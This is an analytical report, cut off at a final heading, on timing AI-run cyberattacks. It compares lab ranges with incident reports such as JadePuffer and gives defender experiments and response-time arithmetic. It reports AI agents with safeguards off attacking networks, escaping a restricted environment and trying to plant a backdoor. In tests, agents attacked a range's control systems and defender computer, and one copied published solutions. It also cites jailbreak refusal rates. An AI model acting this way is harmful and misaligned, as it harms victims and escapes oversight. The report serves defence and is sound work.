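All these intervals describe repeated runs on one network. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all well-protected networks, a success on that one network would give a lower bound of only 5% on the share that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat. Results can vary greatly between networks. In some of the eight that Liu and colleagues built, the best agents took over nearly every machine that could be taken over, and in others they got no further than the entry point. One run on each of twelve networks would therefore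 give a better estimate of how often an agent succeeds against companies in general than twelve runs on one network.

### What a fastest run does establish

A single verified run proves that an attack can succeed within that time under those conditions. The run of 5 hours and 18 minutes shows that an AI agent doesn't need a full day to get through a network like Zero Energy from that starting position with its safeguards off. Slower or failed runs don't weaken that proof. Another run or a better model may be faster, so the time isn't a limit on how fast an attack can be.

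The fastest times also matter to criminals, who can attack a hundred companies and profit from the few they compromise quickly. But defenders need to know how often attacks are that fast, and they can't estimate this from the fastest time without knowing the number of runs.

### What a timing report should disclose

Readers can make these calculations themselves if a tester publishes at least the following:

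- Every run, including failures, refusals and crashes, and any practice runs on the same network.
- The stopping rule, and what actually ended each run.
- The budgets in hours, tokens, steps and money, and how many copies ran at once.
- Every human intervention, such as breaking a loop.
- The events that started and stopped the clock. AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from outside the network and from an existing foothold, Thesis9 reports, which will separate the time to break in from the time to spread.
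- The distribution of times, ideally as a list with one time per run.

A few lines would be enough to report the test of the hypothetical agent with the 30% success rate. The agent had ten runs on one network, with one copy running at a time, no practice runs and no human help. Each run was timed from the first login to the last byte of stolen data. The limit was five hours, with no cap on tokens, steps or spending. Three runs succeeded, each after two hours, and the other seven reached the limit.

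## Timings from real attacks that used AI

Testers record when an attack starts and stops, but investigators of a real attack have to work out both times from whatever records survive. They also have to decide whether the attacker used AI. Security companies published several such cases in 2026, with durations from eight minutes to more than two weeks.

### Reconstructing an attack from logs

Investigators time real attacks using the records that computers keep. A directory server logs each login, a cloud provider logs each request to its services, and security software logs the programs that run on a machine. Investigators put these entries in order and measure from the earliest one that belongs to the attacker. The measured period may end when stolen data leaves the victim's systems or when the attacker encrypts the files.

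Cloud logs can be precise to a fraction of a second. *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS*, by the software company Elastic, reconstructs an AI-run intrusion from the request log that Amazon's cloud service keeps. At one point the attacker made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, but the whole intrusion lasted 16 days.

The start of an attack is often hard to find, because an attacker who logs in with a stolen password looks like an employee, and companies delete old logs. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) describes an attack on a group of British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group. The security company Bitdefender investigated but could not determine how the attacker got in. The earliest trace dates from 10 September, when the attacker took passwords stored in the schools' backup system. The attacker must already have had access by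 then, so timing the attack from that trace would make it look faster than it was.

Some attacks also have no reliable stop time. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes an attack that the cloud security company Sysdig recorded in June 2026 and attributes to an attacker it calls JadePuffer. The attacker's code included a comment that the victim's data was "already backed up" to another server. Clark treats this as an unverified claim by the AI agent because Sysdig found nothing to confirm it. The time to exfiltration therefore cannot be measured, even though Sysdig logged some of the attack's steps to the second.

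### How investigators infer that AI took part

A log entry shows which command ran, but not whether a person or a model wrote it. Investigators therefore look for habits typical of language models. JadePuffer's code was full of comments explaining each step and which databases were most worth attacking. Clark argues that people don't annotate throwaway commands this way. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that an agent ran the attack, because a person can ask a chatbot for a script and launch it by hand.

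Some of the other traces are less distinctive. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' response team, describes a ransomware attack in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* and advises defenders to look for Markdown files (text files with simple formatting) and Python caches. But Python creates caches no matter who runs it, and many programmers write their notes in Markdown. Unit 42 also found Markdown files that passed information between agents and from one session to the next. These are much better evidence of AI use, because a person working alone would have little need for them.

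Invented details can be better evidence of AI use than style. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who tried to enter cloud accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321. One of the attacker's scripts also tried to download code from an Anthropic page that does not exist. Language models often make up plausible names and numbers, and a person would have had little reason to invent these. The attacker also named one session "claude-session", but attackers can choose any label, so this could be a joke or a false trail.

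Investigators also look at pace. In the JadePuffer attack, the agent created an administrator account and failed to log in to it at 19:34:36. By 19:35:07 it had sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and created a new one in a different way. The login worked 11 seconds later. Clark argues that a person would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the error, find its cause and write the repair. A person with a ready-made script could have been as quick, but only if they had expected that particular failure. The attacker corrected several other unexpected failures in the same session, each with a fix suited to the problem, so a prepared script is unlikely.

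In the school attacks, the evidence for AI use is that the time between retries varied little. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) reports that the attacker repeated a failed command unchanged after 41 seconds, altered one part of it 49 seconds later, and rewrote it completely for a different tool 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. All nine retries took 40 to 101 seconds, however much the attacker had changed, while starting a different task took several minutes. Bitdefender concludes that a person was probably choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries. That is plausible, but nine retries is a small sample. Bitdefender also had no access to the attacker's own computer, so it can't rule out that a person was copying text to and from a chatbot.

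Extreme speed is not evidence that an attack used a language model. In the burst that Elastic found, the requests came about 2.5 milliseconds apart, far too fast for a model to read each result before making the next request. An ordinary script must have sent them, though an AI agent may have written or launched it. An agent takes seconds or minutes to make its own decisions, and the sign of one is a quick and correct response to something unexpected.

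The best evidence in the JadePuffer case is that the attacker read and understood ordinary prose. In sessions weeks apart, it responded to text planted in the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood that text. A conventional scanning program could not have done this. But Clark does not publish the text or the attacker's response, so outsiders can't judge them.

Attackers sometimes admit to using AI, as the one in Unit 42's case did while negotiating the ransom. An attacker knows better than anyone how the attack worked, but has a reason to exaggerate when demanding money. In this case, files on the victim's systems support the attacker's statement. AI was almost certainly involved in that case and in JadePuffer's, and probably in the other attacks described here.

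### From nine days to 72 minutes

Most incident statistics combine attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't. Unit 42 has published times to exfiltration from its own investigations for several years. News accounts often quote these times as evidence that AI is making attacks faster, but they are not all the same kind of figure.

| Incidents from | Time to exfiltration | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
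| 2021 | 9 days | Median |
| 2023 | 2 days | Median |
| 2024 | 285 minutes | Fastest quarter of intrusions |
| 2025 | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter of intrusions |

The two medians come from Palo Alto Networks' *Today's Attack Trends* (2024), which also reports that attackers took data within a day in about 45% of cases. The company's press release, carried in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), attributes both the 72 and the 285 minutes to the fastest 25% of intrusions. Palo Alto Networks also writes of "the fastest cases", a less exact phrase that could mean only a handful. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* presents the 72 minutes as the time attackers need in general.

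That could still mean either the average time of the fastest quarter or the time by which a quarter of attackers had taken data. The 2024 figures settle the matter. According to Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025), attackers took data in under five hours in 25% of that year's incidents, and in under one hour in one in five. About four-fifths of the fastest quarter therefore took less than an hour. Even if these had all taken the full hour, and the rest the full five hours, the average for the fastest quarter would have been

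0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 108 minutes

which is far below 285. The 285 minutes must therefore be the time by which a quarter of attackers had taken data, and the 72 minutes is presumably the same measure a year later.

If so, the fourfold fall reflects a fairly small change in the share of fast attacks. In 2024, about 20% of attackers took data within 60 minutes and 25% within 285 minutes. In 2025, 25% did so within 72 minutes. The share who needed 72 minutes or less rose by about five percentage points at most, provided the company counted cases the same way in both years. Few attacks in 2024 took between one and five hours, so this small rise was enough to move the 25% mark from nearly five hours to just over one.

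The nine-day figure is a median and the 72-minute figure covers the fastest quarter of attacks, so the 180-fold difference between them does not measure how much attacks sped up. The median fell by a factor of 4.5 between 2021 and 2023. Palo Alto Networks also describes the under-five-hour figure for 2024 as three times faster than in 2021, which would put the 2021 equivalent at roughly 14 hours. A drop from 14 hours to 72 minutes would mean attacks became about twelve times faster in four years.

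### Who hires investigators, and what else changed

Unit 42's 2026 report covers just over 750 major incidents, all at organisations that hired Unit 42 to investigate. Companies rarely hire investigators for an attack that their software blocked within minutes, and never for one they didn't notice. Many small companies can't afford outside help. The sample therefore consists mostly of attacks that did serious harm, at organisations with the money to investigate.

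A change in the mix of cases an investigator handles can lower the reported times even if no attacker gets faster. Suppose data theft takes one hour in a cloud account and two days in an office network. If cloud cases rise from 20% to 30% of the investigator's work, the cutoff for the fastest quarter of cases falls from two days to one hour.

Attackers have also changed their methods in ways that need no AI. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in logins and permissions played a material part in nearly 90% of its investigations, and an attacker with a working login can skip much of the work of breaking in. The company also reports that more attackers now skip encryption and go straight to stealing data, partly because it is faster. Kutscher found that the group that breaks in now often passes its access to a second group within seconds rather than hours.

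The median had already fallen from nine days to two by 2023, too early for AI agents to explain the drop. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of fewer than two of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated corporate network. In its *Incident Response Report* (2025), Palo Alto Networks attributed the growing speed of intrusions to automation and streamlined hacking toolkits. A year later, it attributed the increase mostly to AI.

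AI may well have contributed to the more recent fall. Palo Alto Networks says it has seen attackers use AI for reconnaissance, phishing, writing scripts and running operations. But the company would have to compare attacks with and without AI on similar targets to show how much time this saved.

### Five attacks on one template

The individual cases give better evidence of what AI did, but the way they were timed varies as much as it does in the laboratory tests. The first case below was not a ransomware attack.

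| Attack | Start | Stop | Duration | Human role | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion (Sysdig, November 2025) | Theft of a working login | Administrator rights | 8 minutes | Unclear | Code style, invented account numbers, pace |
| JadePuffer (Sysdig, June 2026) | Takeover of an internet-facing server | Deletion of databases | Not published | Chose the victim and set up the servers | Comments in code, 31-second repair, response to planted text |
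| Cloud extortion (Sygnia, published July 2026) | Initial access through an internet-facing application | Control of much of the cloud | About 72 hours | One attacker, share of the work unclear | Scripts, structured reports, many tasks at once |
| Ransomware intrusion (Unit 42, published September 2026) | Break-in through a public interface | Not defined | Under 10 hours | Set objectives and made the main decisions | Attacker's statement, files shared between agents |
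| 3AM attack on schools (Bitdefender, September 2026) | Unknown; first trace on 10 September | Encryption on 19 September | About 9 days | Probably chose each task | Steady retry times, coding errors |

### Eight minutes to administrator rights

In Sysdig's first case, the attacker found a working login that the victim had left in publicly readable cloud storage. The attacker had created keys to an administrator's account eight minutes after taking the login. Brucato and Clark include the search for administrator accounts in that time, but not the search for the exposed login.

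The attacker had a large head start because the stolen login could read most of the account's settings and change a small program that ran with administrator rights. The attacker rewrote that program three times. The first attempt targeted a user with "admin" in the name who lacked administrator rights, and a later one succeeded.

Brucato and Clark report no encryption and no ransom demand. The attacker collected internal data, ran AI models at the victim's expense and rented a powerful machine costing $32.77 an hour, then shut it down after five minutes. The purpose is unclear, but it may have been to train a model or resell computing power.

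The eight minutes do not prove that AI made the attack faster, because the route to administrator rights was already publicly documented. Sysdig had earlier set up decoy systems to attract attackers and found that cloud attacks took only minutes, according to a summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

### How autonomous was JadePuffer?

Clark calls JadePuffer the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", with a language model running the whole extortion operation. The agent took over one server, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases. It used more than 600 distinct pieces of code.

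Clark describes the attack as happening in "a compressed window" but gives no total duration and times only a few parts of it, so readers can't calculate how long the whole attack took. For example, the agent spent about eight minutes checking whether it could get out of the database and into the machine underneath, and took two minutes to correct its ransom note.

A person did more than the phrase "end-to-end" suggests. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a human chose the victim, pointed the operation at it and set up the servers behind it. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator password that it had not found on the first server. Clark's report leaves the origin of the password open, while CyberScoop takes its use as a sign that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. If so, a person completed one of the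 most important steps of the attack before the agent started.

*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who objects that many reports overlook this person. Walton thinks the operator was an amateur who let the model encrypt data without saving the key and gave no Bitcoin address for payment. Failing to save the key was a serious mistake, because the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. Walton's point about the address is less certain. The address in the ransom note is a common example in Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from memory, but it also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the operator controls that wallet.

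Clark and Walton mostly agree about what happened. A person prepared the attack, and the model then chose, ran and corrected the commands. Nobody knows how long the preparation took, so the attack's total time is unknown. The key was lost, so the attacker could not have returned the data in exchange for a ransom, but a test that stopped at encryption would still count the attack as a success.

The attacker came back in July. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent got into the same server and tried to escape the restricted environment where its code ran. It revised its scripts until one worked. Clark says this took 5 minutes and 24 seconds, although the timestamps in the same report give 5 minutes and 27 seconds. Sysdig again found no evidence that data had been stolen.

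The server was probably one of Sysdig's decoys. It contained planted text, Sysdig used the label "captured artifact" when it logged a file the attacker had saved there, and the attacker still got in through the same flaw after Sysdig had published its first report. If so, the July timing is part test and part real attack, because a real criminal was working on a target that defenders had prepared.

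### 72 hours in a company's cloud

*Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an extortion case investigated by the Israeli security company Sygnia. A lone attacker obtained a key to the victim's cloud through a weak internet-facing application. The attacker then used AI to do four things at once: look for more passwords, create ways to get back in, copy databases, and disrupt services to show the victim what further damage was possible.

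Accounts differ on what the 72 hours cover. A summary in Elektrine's *Sygnia* counts from initial access to broad control of the cloud, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* gives about 72 hours as the length of the whole intrusion. Neither account gives the time to exfiltration. The attacker copied data while carrying out the other tasks, so the first data may have left long before the third day.

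Sygnia estimates that the same attack would otherwise have taken weeks. ThaiCERT, Thailand's cybersecurity response team, specifies in *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) that it would have taken one person several weeks. Parallel work could account for much of the difference. One person doing four three-day tasks in sequence would need twelve days, while four agents doing them at the same time would need three, even if no agent worked faster than the person.

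The victim also made the attack easier. Muncaster lists gaps in its monitoring, login controls and incident preparation. A company that had noticed the disruption on the first day might have ended the attack then, and Sygnia would have recorded a much shorter time for a reason unrelated to the attacker's speed.

### Under ten hours, with a person in charge

In Unit 42's case, the attacker broke in through a public interface and sent agents to map the internal systems. Other agents searched the victim's code for passwords, used them to take over the store that held its administrator credentials, and then obtained keys to its cloud. Finally, the attacker used the victim's AI service to support further attacks, at the victim's expense.

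Unit 42 writes that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but also that a person set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. These statements are consistent if "autonomously" refers only to carrying out the steps. The agents read their results and planned again without waiting for the person, which removed much of the idle time between steps. They also tried to plant a backdoor, but a rule requiring approval for changes to the company's code stopped them.

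The attack was part of a ransomware case and led to negotiations, but the published timeline includes no encryption. It includes the theft of credentials but not of business data. The ten hours may therefore end before the damage that the victim was asked to pay for.

Unit 42 estimates that human operators would have needed around two weeks for an attack on this scale, which it compares to the coordinated work of several red teams. This estimate is an expert judgement, not a measurement from a timed attack. The agents also set up several overlapping ways to keep access and, at the attacker's direction, wrote an 80-page audit of the victim's security. A criminal working by hand might have skipped these steps. Two weeks may be a fair estimate for repeating all of this by hand, but too long for someone who only wanted enough access to demand a ransom.

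### Nine days in a group of schools

The attack on the British schools was the slowest of the five cases. The attacker took the backup passwords on 10 September and tested connections to other machines on the 12th and 13th. On the 14th they created two administrator accounts, and afterwards copied out 40 financial files. On the 19th they linked three of the schools' separate networks and spread through them to 50 machines within about three hours. The ransomware encrypted 37 of those machines.

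Coker describes activity on only five of the ten dates. A model that answers in under two minutes can't shorten gaps of several days by much. If it saved five minutes on each of the nine retries that Baciu describes, it would have saved 45 minutes out of nine days. It may have saved more elsewhere, but the length of the attack depended mainly on when the person chose to continue.

The link between the networks would have failed if any setting on either side had been wrong. Baciu thinks this kind of task suits a model, which can read an error message and try again, but calls the idea "interpretation and not a finding". Coker's news report omits that caution and presents the three hours as the clearest example of people and AI working together. The three hours are a useful measure of how fast the attacker spread, but weak evidence of how fast an AI agent can spread.

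### How the real times compare with laboratory times

Real and laboratory times agree best for single steps. The agent that Happe and Cito tested in 2025 took about 89 seconds on average to update its plan and choose its next task. The retries in the schools took 40 to 101 seconds, and JadePuffer's repair took 31 seconds. All these delays are plausible for a model that has to read a result and write a reply.

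Real and test timings also agree fairly well for short stages in which the attacker starts with some access and follows a short chain of known weaknesses. Under these conditions, Sysdig's attacker gained administrator rights in a real cloud in eight minutes, and Zealot reportedly stole data from a test cloud in two to three minutes. Criminals sometimes start in much the same position as the agent in an assumed-breach test. *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one group gave an AI coding agent a login or an existing way in before it attacked.

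For whole attacks, real and laboratory times differ widely. The three ransomware or extortion cases with a published duration took just under ten hours, about three days and about nine days, while Cato's agent took 40 minutes and Palo Alto Networks' simulation took 25. The real durations include pauses and human decisions, and the attackers also did work that the tests left out, such as disrupting services or preparing several ways back in. Unit 42's case falls between the fastest and the median time of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy (5.3 and 15.4 hours), probably by coincidence, because the networks and goals differ so much. The short laboratory times are still within the range of real attacks, since attackers stole data within an hour in about one in five of Unit 42's 2024 cases.

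Some AI attacks are fast in a way these clocks don't measure. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to collect logins from many outside parties, though not in a ransomware attack. Even 2,000 logins in six hours would be about one every eleven seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long it would take to get from one of those logins to a company's data.

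Unlike AISI's published results, the real cases also leave out failures. Nobody hires an investigator for an attack that failed at the login page, and a security company has little reason to write about a clumsy AI attack that its software blocked. These five cases therefore can't show how often AI attacks succeed or how long a typical one takes. Investigators may also have counted some AI attacks as human ones because the attacks left no recognisable trace of a model.

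## How test networks differ from real ones

Most test networks are smaller than a company's, with less background activity and no defenders, so an agent probably finishes sooner there than it would in a real attack. But testers impose limits that criminals don't face, such as a cap on tokens, which make agents look slower or less capable than they are.

| Feature of the test | Likely bias | Reason |
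|---|---|---|
| No active defender | Time too short | Nobody cuts off the agent's access |
| Few machines, little clutter | Time too short | There is less to search |
| No real employees | Unclear | Nobody opens a phishing message, but nobody reports one either |
| Planted path | Time too short | A route certainly exists |
| Supplied login or foothold | Time too short | The clock leaves out the break-in |
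| Little data to copy | Time too short | Copying takes seconds |
| Model safeguards off | Time too short for ordinary users | The model rarely refuses |
| Few ways in | Time too long | Real attackers can choose among many mistakes |
| Capped budget | Success rate too low | Slow successes count as failures |
| No internet access | Time too long | The agent can't look anything up or fetch tools |

### Size, clutter and internal barriers

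The Last Ones has about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, while a large company may have thousands. A bigger network takes longer to search, but the number of machines is a poor guide to how long an attack takes.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on two undefended networks built for professional exercises. One imitates a technology company and has about 20 machines. In the better of two sessions, the agent took over most of it in 4 hours and 11 minutes. The other has about 15 machines, split between a healthcare provider and a government agency, and took the agent about 48 hours over several sessions. The researchers also used some of those sessions to compare agent set-ups, so a direct attempt might have been quicker.

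The smaller network probably took longer because each organisation has its own firewalls and account system, which forced the agent to do much of the work twice. The company network had default passwords on its monitoring system, and the agent got through the network without exploiting any software flaws. Realistic times therefore depend more on internal barriers and passwords than on adding machines.

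Clutter slows defenders too. In August 2026 CISA published the results of simultaneous attacks by its human red team on two American organisations. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that security staff at one of them, a government services body, received alerts about the intrusion but didn't act on them. The real alerts were buried among thousands of false alarms from ordinary business activity. Staff closed one alert as a false alarm because they couldn't establish who owned a server or what it was for. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that one of the two organisations learned of the breach only when CISA told it.

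An intruder is far easier to spot in a cyber range with little ordinary traffic than on a busy company's network. Adding a defender to such a range corrects the bias of testing without one, but may make detection look easier than it would be for the company's staff.

### Employees

Real employees give an attacker openings that a range may lack. At the government services body, CISA's team gained control of an internal email address, used it to send phishing messages and got onto four workstations. The team later found passwords that an administrator had saved in readable form. On the two-organisation network, the agent that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested sent 21 phishing messages in one session and gained nothing from them. If nobody in a range reads email, phishing can't work there, however good the messages are.

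Employees take hours or days to open a message, and some report it. They also notice when an account locks or a machine behaves oddly. Their presence may make an attack more likely to succeed but also longer, and none of the published timing tests measures either effect.

### Planted paths and supplied access

Unit 42 planted the chain of weaknesses that Zealot followed, whereas AISI planted no weaknesses in Zero Energy. On a real network, an attack route may take much longer to find, or may not exist.

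The individual weaknesses in test networks are often realistic. CISA's team began its attack on the government services body by using default passwords on a web application. It took over the Windows domain of the second organisation, a water company, with a password left in a readable configuration file. These mistakes closely resemble those in the simulated technology company.

Many tests also give the agent a head start. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, covers only lateral movement and the steps around it. In the easier of its two scenarios, an administrator is already logged in to the machine the agent controls, so a powerful login is within reach. In the harder one, the agent starts with administrator rights on a machine that leads to other parts of the network. The agent also receives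 background facts, such as how the organisation names its machines. A real attacker might need weeks to gain this access and information.

Even from there, the agents often failed. They did best when an expert had written the plan for them. Mamun and colleagues blame badly formed commands, failure to keep track of credentials, and an unstable test environment. An unstable environment can make an agent look worse than it is. In a commercial practice lab that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, dropped connections and software faults cut short 8 of 10 runs with an older Claude model.

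Leftovers from an earlier attack can make the next one faster. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Testers can prevent this by resetting the network between runs. But if a company has only partly cleaned up after an intrusion, its next attacker may be faster than tests on a clean network would suggest.

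### How much data has to leave

A test may end when the agent has copied one small file. A real extortion group may want hundreds of gigabytes, and copying them takes time that depends on the connection:

copying time = amount of data ÷ connection speed

A connection of 100 megabits per second moves 12.5 megabytes per second, since a byte is eight bits. At that speed, it moves about 19 gigabytes in 25 minutes and takes about 22 hours to move one terabyte.

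| Data | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes | 8 seconds | Under 1 second |
| 19 gigabytes | 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes |

If Palo Alto Networks' simulation ran over the slower of these connections, and its 25 minutes ended when the copying finished, it copied less than 19 gigabytes, because the earlier stages took some of that time.

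Some real attackers have faster connections. The RansomHub group that took 500 gigabytes from a municipal government within seven hours must have averaged at least 159 megabits per second, even if it started copying as soon as it got in. Copying between two accounts at the same cloud provider can be faster still, because the data never passes through an office's internet connection.

A better AI agent doesn't make the network connection faster. If an intrusion takes 40 minutes and the attacker then copies a terabyte at 100 megabits per second, the whole attack lasts almost 23 hours, and an agent that works twice as fast saves only 20 minutes. The agent could save much more time by picking out the most damaging files so that there is less to copy. Defenders have most of a day to notice such a large transfer, although they can't recover data that has already left the network.

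### Safeguards switched off

AISI disabled the safeguards of the models it tested on Zero Energy. OpenAI's *path to astra* gives some idea of the difference this makes. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions on cyberattacks (jailbreaks), Astra refused 91.5% of requests with its safeguards on, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need on average about 12 attempts for each answer from Astra (1 ÷ 0.085) and between two and three for each answer from GPT-5.6 Sol. That would add a lot of time to a long attack. Real attempts aren't independent, because a wording that works once may keep working. But OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts may make later ones harder.

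A time measured without safeguards may be about right for someone with a downloadable model. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly reverse engineering, but complied after being asked a few more times. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove much of its training to refuse. The best downloadable models in AISI's comparison trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so criminals may be able to match today's times without a jailbreak within the next year.

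### Limits that make attackers look weaker

If a test network has only one planted attack path, an agent that misses one step fails. Real networks usually have more than one path. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put a defender on one of two web servers in a six-machine test network. The attacker went in through the other server, which had the same flaw, and still reached four of its six targets. An attacker needs only one vulnerable server or weak password, and a large company may have dozens of servers with a shared flaw and thousands of employees with weak passwords.

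Caps on tokens or time hide how far a determined attacker could get with more of either. But they can also make attacks look faster than they are, because the average leaves out attacks that would have succeeded after the cap.

Testers often block internet access, which denies the agent documentation and tools that a criminal would have. But in the commercial practice lab, one agent with internet access found published solutions and copied them. It had reached 19 of 27 targets, but the researchers could confirm only 14 as its own work and threw out the run. Agents that got stuck also attacked the range's own control systems and the defender's computer, until the researchers told them not to. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models under test had broken into real outside systems, which is a good reason to isolate ranges even though isolation makes them less realistic.

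### Experiments with an active defender

AISI says its evidence on the pace of progress doesn't show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that such tests cost much more and that their results depend on how good the defenders are.

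Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published the most useful comparison, running the same attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, which employs most of the researchers. On the technology company's network and the two-organisation network, the defender knew the layout, had administrator passwords for every machine and started 30 minutes before the attacker. The attacker received little more than the addresses of the outermost machines.

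| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, 1-hour limit | 6 of 6 targets | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines, 1-hour limit | 20 of 30 targets | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Technology company | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | 16 machines in about 48 h | None in 6 h 53 min | None in 4 h 39 min |

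The zeros in the first two rows are from tests in which defenders controlled every machine. On the 30-machine network, a single defender on one machine left the attacker with 18 to 21 targets, about as many as with no defence.

Those zeros are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that nobody could reach any of the servers. A company can't do this for long, because its customers and employees need those servers. A test that also scored the defender on keeping the business running would probably have given a less one-sided result.

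On the technology company's network, the Opus defender nearly tripled the attack time. It changed all the domain passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found the new passwords in the records of the defender's commands. With alias2-mini defending, the attack took about as long as with no defender, and alias2-mini locked itself out of its own computer after four hours.

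Each defended time comes from a single run, and a follow-up study casts doubt on the threefold delay. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 runs on the same two networks, all with a defender, in which the attacker imitated five known hacking groups. On the technology company's network, every run was decided within two to three hours. In one run, the attacker controlled the whole domain after 84 minutes without the defender noticing, a third of the time the earlier undefended attack took. Changes to the harness and instructions between the studies may explain some of this difference, but the threefold delay is not a reliable estimate of how much a defender slows an attack.

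Balassone and colleagues count all ten runs on that network as wins for the attacker, but only nine meet their own definition, which requires control of the domain or at least three machines. In the other run, the attacker got no further than two firewalls.

The study counts nine runs on the two-organisation network as successful defences and one as a draw. It credits the barriers inside the network rather than the defenders, since both defender models got much the same result. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in their passwords and much else, and the study had no undefended runs for comparison. The attacker had about five and a half hours per run, against the 48 hours that the undefended attack had taken, so these runs are censored. Even so, the attackers seem to have done worse against a defender, since the undefended agent had taken three machines in its first session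 of 4 hours and 10 minutes.

How much a defender knows about its own network may matter more than which model it uses. *Blue wins if we cheat (and that's fair)*, a conference talk (Khanna, 2026), describes an AI attacker that easily beat an AI defender when the defender had only general knowledge of company networks. The defender won once it had information about the specific network it was protecting. The published summary gives no numbers, but the result fits CISA's experience at the government services body, where staff couldn't identify one of their own servers. An AI defender given complete documentation in a test may therefore do better than it would at many companies.

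### The race between attack and response

A defender can stop an attack only while it is still going on. The attack therefore succeeds if

attack time < detection time + response time

where detection time runs from the attacker's entry to the moment the defender notices, and response time runs from then until the defender has cut off the attacker's access.

Cato's agent gained administrator rights over a domain in 40 minutes. Suppose a company detects a similar attack after 10 minutes.

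| Response | Detection | Response time | Access cut off after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff investigate and act | 10 min | 60 min | 70 min | The attacker finishes with 30 minutes to spare |
| Software isolates the machine | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min | The attacker is 25 minutes short |

If the company detects the attack at 10 minutes, it has to respond within 30 minutes. A time measured on an undefended range helps to set this target because it shows how long the attacker would need if nobody interfered. A response plan that takes longer than that is too slow for an attack of this kind. A prudent company would aim well below 30 minutes, because another agent or an easier network could produce a faster attack.

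Detection alone can take all the time a defender has. On the two-organisation network, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it after 48, which was soon enough in that test but would have been too late against a 40-minute attack. In three of the follow-up's 20 runs, the defender never detected the attacker. In the others, detection took from 8 minutes to more than two hours.

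Quick detection helps little without a good response. On the technology company's network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. But alias2-mini then did so little that helped that the attacker took over as many machines as it did with no defender.

Real response times are often discouragingly long, but the most quoted averages are a poor measure of how fast a security team acts once it has seen an alert. Tim Freestone of the security company Kiteworks, quoted by ReversingLabs, cites an IBM average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. That average includes intrusions that went unnoticed for months.

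The inequality also can't predict whether a real attack will succeed, because an attack may have more than one round. At the water company, staff noticed CISA's first malicious program and disconnected the three infected workstations in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, fast enough to beat a 40-minute attack. The red team then continued from an assumed breach and took over the domain, although the defenders caught it again at the machine that leads to the industrial control network. A criminal would have had to find another way in, which might have taken an hour or never worked.

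An average detection time also leaves out the attacks that nobody detects. Suppose the company with automatic isolation notices 80% of attacks after 10 minutes and never notices the rest. It stops every 40-minute attack that it notices, but the other 20% succeed. They would still succeed if the company cut its response time from five minutes to one, or if the attacker took 40 hours instead of 40 minutes.

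## Comparing AI timings with manual attacks

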